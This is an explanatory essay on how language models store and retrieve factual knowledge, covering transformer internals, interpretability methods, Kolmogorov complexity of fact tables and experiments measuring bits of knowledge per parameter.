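# Retrieval machinery and stored facts in language models: can the compact part be separated from the incompressible part?

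## How a language model answers a factual question

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Training adjusts its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine what the network computes, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Doing this requires facts as well as grammar and style. The model learns these facts during training and stores them among the same parameters that handle punctuation, rather than in a separate database. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those parameters do. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

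Factual recall is a standard test case in the field. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model assigned 65% probability to "basketball". From here on, a fact means an association between an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Michael Jordan, sport, basketball). To answer, the model needs that association stored somewhere in its weights and a way to retrieve it when a prompt requires it.

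### From text to vectors and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Jordan prompt comes to about eight tokens, and an unusual surname might take three or four. Each token has its own row in a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, or list of numbers, so the model starts with one vector per token. At this stage the vector for "Jordan" is the same whether the text is about the player or the country.

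A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP (many papers call it the feed-forward layer), and neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds the result:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers pass information to one another through it. Each layer only adds to the stream, so what it writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position ("of" in the example) by another matrix to get a score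 for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Researchers usually think of directions in this space as representing properties, which they call features. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares features to sliders on a panel. One slider might represent "this is a French word" and another "plays basketball", and each block nudges some of them up or down.

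An attention head, one of several that run in parallel in each attention block, moves information from one position to another. It has two separable parts. One part computes how much weight to give each available position, which determines where the information comes from. The other determines which information the head picks up there and how it writes that information at the destination. In the models discussed here, a head can copy only from its own position and earlier ones, which matters for factual recall. The surname is not yet available at "Michael", and the question is still not available at "Jordan", so any work the model does on the full name there cannot depend on whether the question is about his sport, his team or his birthplace.

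Unlike attention, the MLP works on one position at a time and receives information from other positions only through what attention heads have already copied in. In the standard design, with a residual stream of *d* dimensions, attention has about 4*d*² parameters per layer and the MLP has about 8*d*², or two-thirds of the total.

### A neuron as a key and a value

An MLP consists of many small units called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron has two vectors of its own. The first, *k*, detects a pattern: the neuron takes the dot product of *k* with the incoming vector *x*, which is large when *x* points the same way as *k*. A simple function *f* then turns negative results into zero, or nearly so. The second vector, *v*, is what the neuron writes into the stream, in proportion to how strongly it fired. If one leaves out constant terms, the whole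 block is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ) vₙ

This resembles a soft table lookup, where a query matches some keys better than others and the output blends the corresponding values. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined the contents of this table in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They drew 160 neurons at random and collected, for each one, the 25 training passages that triggered its key most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns the passages shared and found at least one for every key. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

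The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron's value vector favoured most matched the next word of its top passage up to 3.5% of the time. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, so the link is real, but the values hardly form a table with one clear answer per neuron. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero. Neurons also acted in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's favoured token was not the favourite of any single neuron in it.

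Researchers still use the term "key-value memory", though it therefore describes the arithmetic fairly well and the contents only loosely. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula and finds that the keys and values are nearly as interpretable as features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to break a model's vectors into more readable parts. Many recent models add a third matrix to the MLP, which acts as a gate, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. This complicates the formula, but each neuron still writes a fixed vector in proportion to its activation.

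Beckmann uses the Jordan prompt to show how these parts could fit together. First, an attention head copies the "Michael" feature to the position of "Jordan". An MLP there contains a neuron whose key responds to both names at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each name adds 1 to the neuron's input and a constant term subtracts 1.5. Michael Jordan then scores 0.5 and the neuron fires. Michael Phelps and any other Jordan score −0.5, which the function *f* sets to zero. When the neuron fires, its value vector strengthens both "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". A second attention head later copies the relevant part to the position of "of", where it raises the score of the token "basketball".

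After this processing, the vector at "Jordan" is the entity representation. An entity representation is the vector at the last token of a name, from which one can read the entity's attributes. The lookup step is the work that produces it.

Beckmann presents this case as idealised, and the trace by Ameisen and colleagues shows how. They trained a more readable stand-in for the model's MLPs and followed which features influenced which others on this prompt. Two routes led to the answer. One started from the words "plays" and "sport" and raised the scores of sports in general. The other started from the name and raised the score of basketball while lowering that of football. Suppressing the features on either route changed the output a lot but affected the other route much less, which is decent evidence that the two run in parallel. At the "Jordan" position, though, they found a mixed group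 of features rather than one clean neuron or feature. The group, which they label "Michael Jordan and other celebrities", includes one early feature that had already picked out the pair of tokens, several for other famous people, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so it explains what the heads carried to "of" but not why they attended to "Jordan".

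### Ways of looking inside

Almost every experiment on factual recall relies on a few basic tools and ideas.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as the sport of the athlete in the prompt. If the probe succeeds on names outside its training set, the vectors carry that property in an easily readable form. This does not show that the model uses the property. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe detects only correlations, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about a feature in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

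Ablation means replacing a component's output with zero or its average value and seeing what the model can no longer do. This can do damage because the component handles information about the athlete, or merely because it detects that the text is in English, so ablation alone doesn't show which role the component plays.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves some of its internal vectors, and pastes them into a run on a second prompt that differs in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of pasting from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" and checking whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Prompts about two different landmarks reveal the parts of the model that process the entity, while two prompts about the Colosseum, one asking for its city and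 the other for its country, reveal the parts that determine which attribute the model gives. Pasting vectors from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't shows which are sufficient to restore the answer, and pasting in the opposite direction shows which are necessary to keep it.

Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the first unambiguous demonstration, in very small networks, and left open how far the result carries over to real ones. Superposition works when features are rarely active together. For example, a single number can store two features that are usually zero and otherwise positive if the first pushes it up and the second pushes it down. A reading of 3 then means that the first feature has the value 3, and −2 means that the second has the value 2. The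 scheme fails only when both are active at once. Shi and colleagues note that as such features get rarer, a decoder that can cut off negative values recovers both almost perfectly, whereas a purely linear one always misses at least half the variation in each. As a result of superposition, individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as "synergy" and Michael Jordan. Beckmann argues that the key-value account survives this, because the weights still link one direction to another even when neither lines up with a neuron. That seems right, but it means that nobody can read the key-value table one neuron at a time.

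A circuit is the set of components, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. In the idealised example above, the circuit is the head that copies "Michael", the neuron that detects the full name and the head that carries the answer to the token "of". Researchers seldom claim to have found the smallest such set. Sharkey and colleagues add that most published circuits are for tasks that researchers chose because they were easy to define and study, so the successes make the general problem look easier than it is.

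### What makes the description long

A circuit covers one behaviour, so a description of everything a large model does would be enormous. The model itself may not be enormously complicated, just as a phone book is long but has a simple structure.

A one-line rule is enough to find any name in a printed directory with a million entries in alphabetical order: open it in the middle, keep the half where the name belongs, and repeat about twenty times. The entries themselves fill a thousand pages or more, and a complete description of the directory would have to include every one of them. The lookup procedure is still simple, and it would stay the same if the telephone company reassigned every number.

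A tax code can be as thick as the directory, but it is long because it contains many rules, each of which applies to a narrow class of cases, including cases that nobody has met yet. A person could learn to use the directory in a minute but would need years to learn to use the tax code, a difference that page counts would not show.

A full description of a language model may be long because it contains many procedures or because it contains many facts. Which explanation is right affects how much of the model anyone can hope to reverse-engineer. The retrieval mechanism is the computation that turns a question into the right stored value, described without listing the values, and the stored content is the values themselves. These are harder to separate in a language model than in a phone book, where the entries are on paper and the reader already knows the rule for looking them up. In the idealised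 MLP, the key that responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together is part of the machinery that finds the fact, but it is also specific to one man.

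## What it means for stored knowledge to be incompressible

A telephone directory is hard to compress because a subscriber's name doesn't help predict their number. Many of the facts in a language model are similarly unpredictable, and a simple counting argument shows how much storage they need.

### The counting bound

Take a table that gives the sport of each of a million athletes, with 16 sports to choose from. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, call such a table a fact set and define it as a function from K keys (here the athletes) to V values (the sports). Each athlete could play any of the 16 sports whatever the others play, so the number of possible tables is 16 multiplied by itself a million times, or V^K in general. A memory of B bits has 2^B different states. Two tables that differ anywhere need different states,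 since otherwise a reader would get the same answers from both. A memory that can hold any of the tables must therefore satisfy

2^B ≥ V^K, which means B ≥ K log₂ V.

The athletes need 4 million bits. If each parameter can hold p bits, the number of parameters W must satisfy

W ≥ (K log₂ V) / p.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured a capacity of roughly 2 bits per parameter, and at that rate the table takes 2 million parameters. Doubling the number of athletes doubles the parameters needed, but doubling the number of sports adds only one bit per athlete. The bound doesn't depend on how the network finds an answer, so a better retrieval mechanism can't get below it.

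An inefficient encoding can take far more space than the minimum. If a model had one neuron per athlete, as in the idealised Michael Jordan example, and a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, each neuron's two vectors would take up 2,000 parameters, and a table of a million athletes would take up 2 billion. Dugan and colleagues describe a construction of this kind and dismiss it as much too large.

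The bound applies only to a network that can learn any table it is trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that an engineer could build one particular table into the architecture and leave no trainable parameters, so they average over randomly generated datasets. The bound also requires the values to be equally likely. If half of all athletes play football and the rest divide evenly among the other 15 sports, the best possible code needs an average of about 2.95 bits per value, down from 4. This average is the entropy of the distribution.

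Their full version of the bound also counts partial knowledge. A model that assigns a probability of one half to each athlete's true sport holds 3 of the 4 bits. The bound includes the information in the keys, which are the people's names. The synthetic people have names from a pool of 160 million, and knowing which million are in use takes at least another 7 bits per person.

### Rules and residue

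The bound covers tables with no pattern in them. A specific table may have patterns, so we need a measure that applies to individual tables. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, C(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. C(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given y as input, not counting the length of y. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.

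A very short program can generate a table in which every athlete plays football, however many athletes it lists. Most tables have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than tables. At most about one table in a million has a description 20 bits shorter than the full listing.

A fact set x is incompressible, given background knowledge y, if C(x | y) is not much less than the number of bits needed to list its values.

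No algorithm can compute C(x) for every string, and a compression program gives only an upper bound. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that for any fixed set of axioms there is a ceiling, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which nobody can prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. So nobody will prove that the facts in an encyclopaedia are incompressible. The claim rests on a judgement that nothing else we know implies them. That judgement seems very safe for phone numbers.

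Real tables usually mix pattern and accident, and a two-part description handles the mixture. The first part is a model M, which assigns probabilities to possible data. The second is the code that picks out the actual data given those probabilities, which takes about −log₂ P_M(x) bits. Together they can't beat the shortest program by more than a constant:

C(x) ≤ C(M) − log₂ P_M(x) + constant.

The Kolmogorov structure function describes the trade-off between the two. For each budget of α bits, it gives the smallest residue that any model within the budget can leave:

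h(α) = the minimum of −log₂ P_M(x) over all models M with C(M) ≤ α.

Suppose the program is given each athlete's nationality, which doesn't count toward the length of the description, and half of the athletes in each of 200 countries play that country's favourite sport. With almost no bits allowed for the model, the residue is 4 million bits. Adding a list of favourite sports to the model takes 800 bits, at 4 bits per country, and reduces the residue to about 2.95 million bits. If the remaining choices have no pattern, each further bit in the model removes only one bit from the residue, which amounts to copying entries from one part of the description into the other. The boundary between structure and residue is the point where an extra bit in the model stops removing more than one bit from the residue.

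### Two recent uses of the division

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as the first part of a two-part description of its training text. A model with little capacity does best to use it for syntax, which helps with every sentence. As capacity grows, common facts become worth storing, and then rarer ones. What remains is the facts that don't fit and real randomness, such as the choice between two phrasings of the same fact.

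To get quantitative predictions, they invented a source of artificial text, the Syntax-Knowledge model. It picks a piece of knowledge and then uses a syntax component, with a fixed number of parameters, to turn it into a sentence. The picks follow a random process in which customers enter a restaurant one by one and tend to join the fuller tables. When customer n arrives and finds T tables occupied, the probabilities are

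joining a table that has m customers: (m − a) / (n − 1 + b)

starting a new table: (b + aT) / (n − 1 + b)

where a and b are constants. When a is between 0 and 1, new tables keep appearing at a slowing rate, and a few become far more crowded than the rest. Tables stand for pieces of knowledge, so the text never runs out of new facts, and most facts are rare.

For an ideal learner that has seen N sentences, Pan and colleagues prove that the average excess cost per sentence is at most of the order of

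A / N^(1−a) + B / N,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term comes from knowledge and the second from syntax. If a is 0.5, a hundred times more text divides the syntax term by 100 but the knowledge term only by 10.

The researchers also trained models on synthetic biographies in which some people appeared much more often than others. Small models learned only the people who appeared most often, and for each model size there was a frequency below which even long training failed. When everyone appeared equally often, the loss stayed nearly flat as models got bigger, then dropped sharply at a critical size. These results are good evidence about the order in which models acquire facts, but much weaker evidence that a trained model keeps syntax and knowledge apart, because the researchers built that separation into the text source by hand.

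Kolmogorov's definitions give the program unlimited time, which no trained network has. Finzi and colleagues add a time limit T. Among the programs that run within it, they choose the program P that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ (1 / P(X)),

where X is the data. They call the first term epiplexity: the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. The second term, time-bounded entropy, is whatever still looks random to that observer.

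One of their experiments shows why the limit matters. They trained transformers to predict cellular automata, which are rows of binary cells that update by a fixed rule, here for 48 steps. There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits can specify any of them. The transformers quickly learned rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly with more compute, and the estimated epiplexity was high. In a follow-up on rule 54, a model that could work through the intermediate steps overtook the direct predictor once it had enough compute. The estimated epiplexity then fell abruptly, probably because the model had found the short rule. A network can thus contain a long description of something that has a short one, because running the short one would take too many steps.

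The measurements are rough. The easier of the two methods measures the area between the training loss curve and its final level, and typically gives a figure several times larger than the more rigorous method. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) uses the same definition but notes that both methods take too much compute to guide training batch by batch.

Facts that a corpus repeats often count as "structure" here, along with the retrieval machinery, and not as "residue". Suppose a training corpus mentions Michael Jordan's sport a thousand times. Leaving the fact in the residue takes 4 bits at every mention, while storing it in the model takes about 4 bits once. The fact therefore belongs in the model part, next to the grammar, and adds to epiplexity just as a rule would. A dataset could have high epiplexity because it teaches many procedures or because it repeats many arbitrary facts. Separating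 the two requires applying the two-part description to the fact table, where each fact occurs once, rather than to the corpus. The structure then consists of rules that predict values for many keys, and the residue consists of what still has to be listed.

### What the reader already knows

How much remains to be listed depends on the background y. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which introduces a test of obscure factual knowledge, counts a fact as incompressible if nobody can derive, compute or infer its value from other known facts or from regularities in language. Li concedes that no fact is perfectly incompressible and gives the founding year of an institution as an example. Storing the year as an arbitrary 32-bit number takes 32 bits. If the institution is known to date from between 1500 and 2025, only about 500 candidates remain, and specifying one takes about 9 bits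 (log₂ 500). Li calls these 9 bits incompressible, but the figure assumes a reader who knows nothing else about the institution. Knowing the century would reduce it to under 7.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation relative to background knowledge, which is represented by a reference model. A model's memorisation of a passage is the number of bits it saves when the passage is encoded with both models instead of the reference model alone. One of the paper's examples is a question asking for 2^100, followed by its 31-digit answer. Listing the digits takes about 100 bits, but a reader who can multiply doesn't need those bits because they can calculate the answer from the question.

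For ordinary text, their reference is a larger model trained on much more data, including all of the smaller model's training data. If both models have stored the capital of France, that fact adds nothing to the smaller model's memorisation score, even though it takes up room in its parameters. Their measure is well suited to testing what a model retains about particular training passages, but counting stored content requires a reference that lacks the facts being counted.

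In *Tensors and Factual Recall in Language Models*, Wong objects to measuring a database by its number of facts, because patterns among the facts can make one database easier to memorise than another of the same size. The objection is right. C(x | y) accounts for such patterns in principle, but in practice one has to find them first.

### Some hard cases

Most English plurals follow a short rule. If a dictionary has 10,000 nouns and 100 are irregular, marking which ones break the rule takes about 800 bits, or 8 per irregular noun. Storing the irregular forms takes more bits, though they come in families, such as "foot", "tooth" and "goose". The whole table of plurals is therefore highly compressible, but most of the list of exceptions is not. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a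 mathematical version of this mixture. They illustrate it with English verbs, where "jump" becomes "jumped" but "go" becomes "went". In their model, a rule determines most of the yes-or-no labels and the rest are random. If a fifth of the labels are random, half of those will agree with the rule by chance, so a tenth of all labels break it. Encoding the labels then takes 0.47 bits each, compared with 1 bit if there were no rule, so a rule that is right 90% of the time saves only about half the storage.

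Capitals are a weaker case. Suppose there are 200 countries with 16 candidate cities each, and the capital is the largest city in 150 of them. Listing the capitals directly takes 800 bits, or 4 per country. With the rule that the capital is the largest city, it takes about 160 bits to mark the 50 exceptions and 195 to identify their capitals, or about 355 in total. Capitals are therefore partly compressible, to an average of under 2 bits each, but only for a reader who already knows every country's largest city.

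The attributes of one person often predict each other. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each synthetic person a gender, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a working city. The working city is always where the employer has its headquarters. A model that knows the headquarters of all 263 employers can work out the city, so the city adds nothing to the total of about 47.6 bits per person. Real attributes depend on each other less strictly, and storing one saves only as many bits as it reveals about the next. Once a model has stored that Michael Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls, it needs no extra bits to store his sport. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether "basketball" is incompressible on its own, because only the number of bits needed for the whole set of attributes is well defined.

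A university's founding year and the year of its centenary carry the same information, since you can get either one from the other by adding or subtracting 100. Li leaves out questions with computable answers for this reason. But a model that has read both dates many times may well store both and never compute one from the other. Compressibility therefore sets only the minimum a model has to store, and a real model can store much more.

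A canary string is a random sequence planted in documents to check later whether a model was trained on them. Thirty-two random hexadecimal digits take 128 bits to store, and no knowledge of the world reduces that. In practice, software usually produces such strings with a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short secret seed into a long output. Once the output is much longer than the seed, its Kolmogorov complexity is low, because the generator and the seed together make a short program that produces it. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator nevertheless has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial-time computation. A language model without the seed therefore can't compress the string in practice.

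### Incompressible, uninterpretable and unimportant

These three properties are distinct, though people often confuse them. A large table of athletes and their sports may be incompressible, yet anyone can read its entries. The cellular automaton Rule 30 can be fully described in 8 bits, yet the transformers trained on it couldn't predict its behaviour. Finding that part of a network has no short description therefore doesn't show whether that part is intelligible.

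Treating incompressible content as noise is just as wrong. In the training data of Farné and colleagues, the facts are statistically identical to random errors in the labels, so a learner cannot tell them apart. The facts differ from errors because the learner is tested on recalling them as well as on applying the rule to new cases. These goals can conflict. Regularisation, a penalty that discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, can help it learn the rule while making it forget the facts. That would suit someone who cares only about the rule, but it would be a problem for a model that has to give the right dose of a drug.

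## How many bits of knowledge a model holds

The counting bound gives the minimum number of parameters needed to store a given number of facts, but using it requires knowing how many bits a parameter can hold, which has to be measured by experiment. Two research groups trained small models on data whose exact information content they knew. Li tested already trained models on obscure facts to see how knowledge grows with model size.

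### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers from scratch on short biographies of invented people. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and a pronoun gives the gender. They randomly chose one of 50 templates for every sentence and shuffled the sentence order, so the training data repeated the same facts but almost never the same text. They varied the number of people from 10,000 to 10 million and the model size from 1 million to about 500 million parameters.

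To count what a model has learned, they compare how surprising the facts are before and after training. An employer drawn evenly from 263 companies takes about 8 bits to specify, so a model that gives the right one a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise left and gets credit for 7. Only the tokens that carry facts count, so a model earns nothing for predicting stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from". For N people the total is

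bits learned = N × (log₂ N₀ − s₁) + N × (log₂ S₀ − s₂)

where N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and s₁ and s₂ are the bits of surprise that remain per name and per set of attributes. Even a perfect model keeps log₂ N bits of surprise about each name, because it can't know whose biography comes next. With a million people, perfect knowledge comes to 7.3 bits for each name and 47.6 for the attributes, or about 55 million bits altogether. Dividing by the number of parameters gives the capacity.

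When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly all the facts when storing them required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. A million biographies therefore need a model of about 30 million parameters. The capacity per parameter barely changed with the depth or width of the network. It also held when Allen-Zhu and Li changed the number of attributes, the length of the values and the number of possible values.

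Less favourable conditions lowered it, some of them by a lot:

| Change | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|
| Each fact appears 100 times, not 1,000 | About 1 bit per parameter |
| 8-bit weights (rounded after training) | No real loss |
| 4-bit weights (rounded after training) | About 0.7 bits per parameter |
| No MLPs, 1,000 appearances | No real loss |
| No MLPs, 100 appearances | More than 1.5 times lower |
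| Seven-eighths of the text is junk, 100 appearances | Up to 20 times lower |

The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. With longer training, in which each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than with 100 appearances and no junk. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography, much like a website's name at the top of a page, cut the 20-fold loss to twofold. Junk that repeated the same thousand people did not reduce capacity.

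So a network reaches 2 bits when training goes well. A real model may well hold less, because a web corpus mentions many facts far fewer than 1,000 times and surrounds them with useless text.

Given enough repetition, attention layers without MLPs can store as many facts per parameter as a normal transformer, which complicates the key-value picture of factual storage. This doesn't show where a transformer with both attention and MLP layers stores its facts. Allen-Zhu and Li think it uses both, and they report that removing the last layer of a model near its storage capacity can destroy far more than that layer's share of the knowledge. But the last layer also helps retrieve facts, so the loss could come from broken retrieval as much as from missing content.

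They also checked whether the models could use the facts they had stored. After some training on questions such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people, the models could answer such questions about the other half nearly as well as they could complete the original biographies. This depended on the varied wording of the biographies. Models trained on one fixed text per person stored almost as many bits but could answer hardly any of these questions.

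### Random strings and 3.6 bits

A model can predict a passage of ordinary text because it has memorised the passage or because it has learned how English works. Morris and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by training on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore takes 11 bits to encode and each string takes 704, and knowing one string doesn't help predict another. The number of bits memorised is the total for the dataset minus the number needed to encode it using the trained model.

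When models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters were trained on larger and larger sets of strings, each model memorised the small sets completely. As the sets grew, the amount memorised levelled off, and that level was taken as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged about 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights, and a line fitted across model sizes gave 3.6. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. Switching to 32-bit weights raised the average from 3.51 to only 3.83, so most of the added precision did not store anything. All these figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the best possible weights.

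Several differences could explain why models stored 3.6 bits per parameter on random strings and 2 on the biographies, though neither paper isolates the cause. Every model in the random-string experiment trained for a million steps of 2,048 strings, so the 6.86-million-parameter model would see a dataset just large enough to fill it about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training beyond 1,000 appearances would help much, but they didn't test anywhere near 57,000. The random strings also have no grammar or templates to learn. And the model only has to continue a string it has seen, whereas the biographies require it to connect a name with a value across changing sentences.

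Once a model is full of random strings, it stops storing more, but real text also contains patterns that a model can learn instead. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on short passages from the web, predictions on unseen text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the training set exceeded that capacity, a pattern called double descent. They suggest that a model with no room left to store passages one by one has to use what the passages have in common. The timing fits this explanation well but can't prove it alone, because double descent appeared at the same point with random strings, which have no shared patterns to learn. With the largest training sets, the models completed passages they had trained on about as often as passages they had never seen, so their successes came from general patterns.

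### The sum for an 8-billion-parameter model

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits, it holds about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the stored information is between an eighth and a quarter of the file size.

Two gigabytes could hold nearly 1.8 billion founding years at 9 bits each, if the names of the institutions took up no space. But that is tiny compared with the training text. Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at the higher capacity, it has one bit for roughly every 500 tokens, so it can't have kept more than a small fraction of the detail.

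Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They put those sources at 20.5 billion words and believe they contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than about 0.7 bits per word. Nobody has measured how much knowledge each word contains, so their estimate of what the model could store is a guess.

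Both ends of the 2-to-3.6-gigabyte range are also extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest biography models had about 1/16 as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter model, and the largest random-string models had 1/400 as many. A real model also uses some of its parameters for grammar, arithmetic and other tasks, so the range is best read as an upper limit on the facts it can store.

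### Quizzing finished models

Commercial models don't come with a list of the facts they trained on, so the methods above don't work on them. Li released *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* in April 2026 to work around this, and revised it after criticism. The figures here come from the revised version unless otherwise noted.

The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway, tier 5 one about the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and tier 7 one about which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). Most of the harder questions either come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or ask for a computer scientist's research field along with a paper, system, institution or co-author.

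Six reference models, which Li calls landmarks, determine the tiers. The smallest is a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. The fifth is Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion, and the sixth is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google hasn't disclosed. A question belongs to tier 3, for instance, if the third landmark gets it right and the second doesn't. All six landmarks miss the questions in tier 7.

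A model's score is its share of right answers, averaged over the tiers. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with sizes from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). For 8 billion parameters, the fitted line gives 38.6%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.2%, and three other models of that size scored between 42% and 46%.

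Some of these are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active. If a fact can be stored in any expert, knowledge should depend on the total number of parameters. Across the 41 mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total size predicted knowledge better (R² = 0.67) than active size did (R² = 0.41).

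That gap overstates the difference. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran Li's April analysis and pointed out that most of the models have 10 to 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R² by itself. When they predicted each model's size from its score, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiment is better evidence. Their model with 32 experts used about 9% of its parameters on any one token, yet it stored only 1.3 times less per total parameter than an ordinary transformer.

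### Skills shrink and facts don't

Small models have become much more capable. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured the rate of improvement using a ratio they call capability density. This is the estimated number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to match a given model's test scores, divided by the number the given model has. A 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

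They applied this to 29 open models, using five tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density achieved so far doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they named the Densing Law. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with about 35% of the parameters.

If obscure facts followed the same law, newer models should outscore older ones of the same size on Li's questions. Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 by fitting

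score = b₀ + b₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + b₂ × (release date in months)

With b₁ at 0.149 and a doubling every 3.5 months (the figure Li uses), the Densing Law predicts a b₂ of 0.149 × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5, or about +0.0129, which is 15 percentage points a year. The fitted value was +0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

Li ran the same kind of fit on scores that developers had published for standard tests:

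| Test | Models | R² with size | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.910 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.904 | +0.03 |
| MMLU (multi-subject exam) | 30 | 0.705 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 25 | 0.689 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.520 | +1.99 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the faster models of a given size have improved on it. This is expected if a model's parameters hold both compressible skills and incompressible facts. Better training can replace a procedure with a shorter one that does the same job, freeing parameters for other uses, but it can't compress a list of founding years below its entropy.

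The Densing Law describes the best model at each date, while Li's fit describes the average one, so the two slopes aren't strictly comparable. But averaging can't fully explain the difference between them, because the table shows a steep trend for GPQA Diamond and almost none for facts under the same fit.

The flat trend has held up well. Sturgeon and Chan added controls for developer and model family, removed the open-weight landmarks, and varied how they scored the answers, and the monthly change always stayed within 0.004 of zero. But the trend depends on counting total parameters. With active parameters in the formula, Li's estimate rises to +0.0084. Sturgeon and Chan also note that Xiao and colleagues never meant their law to cover recall of facts, and they doubt the law itself, partly because developers have been using more and more computing power to train small models. If that extra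 training explains much of the rise in density, less of the rise comes from shorter procedures.

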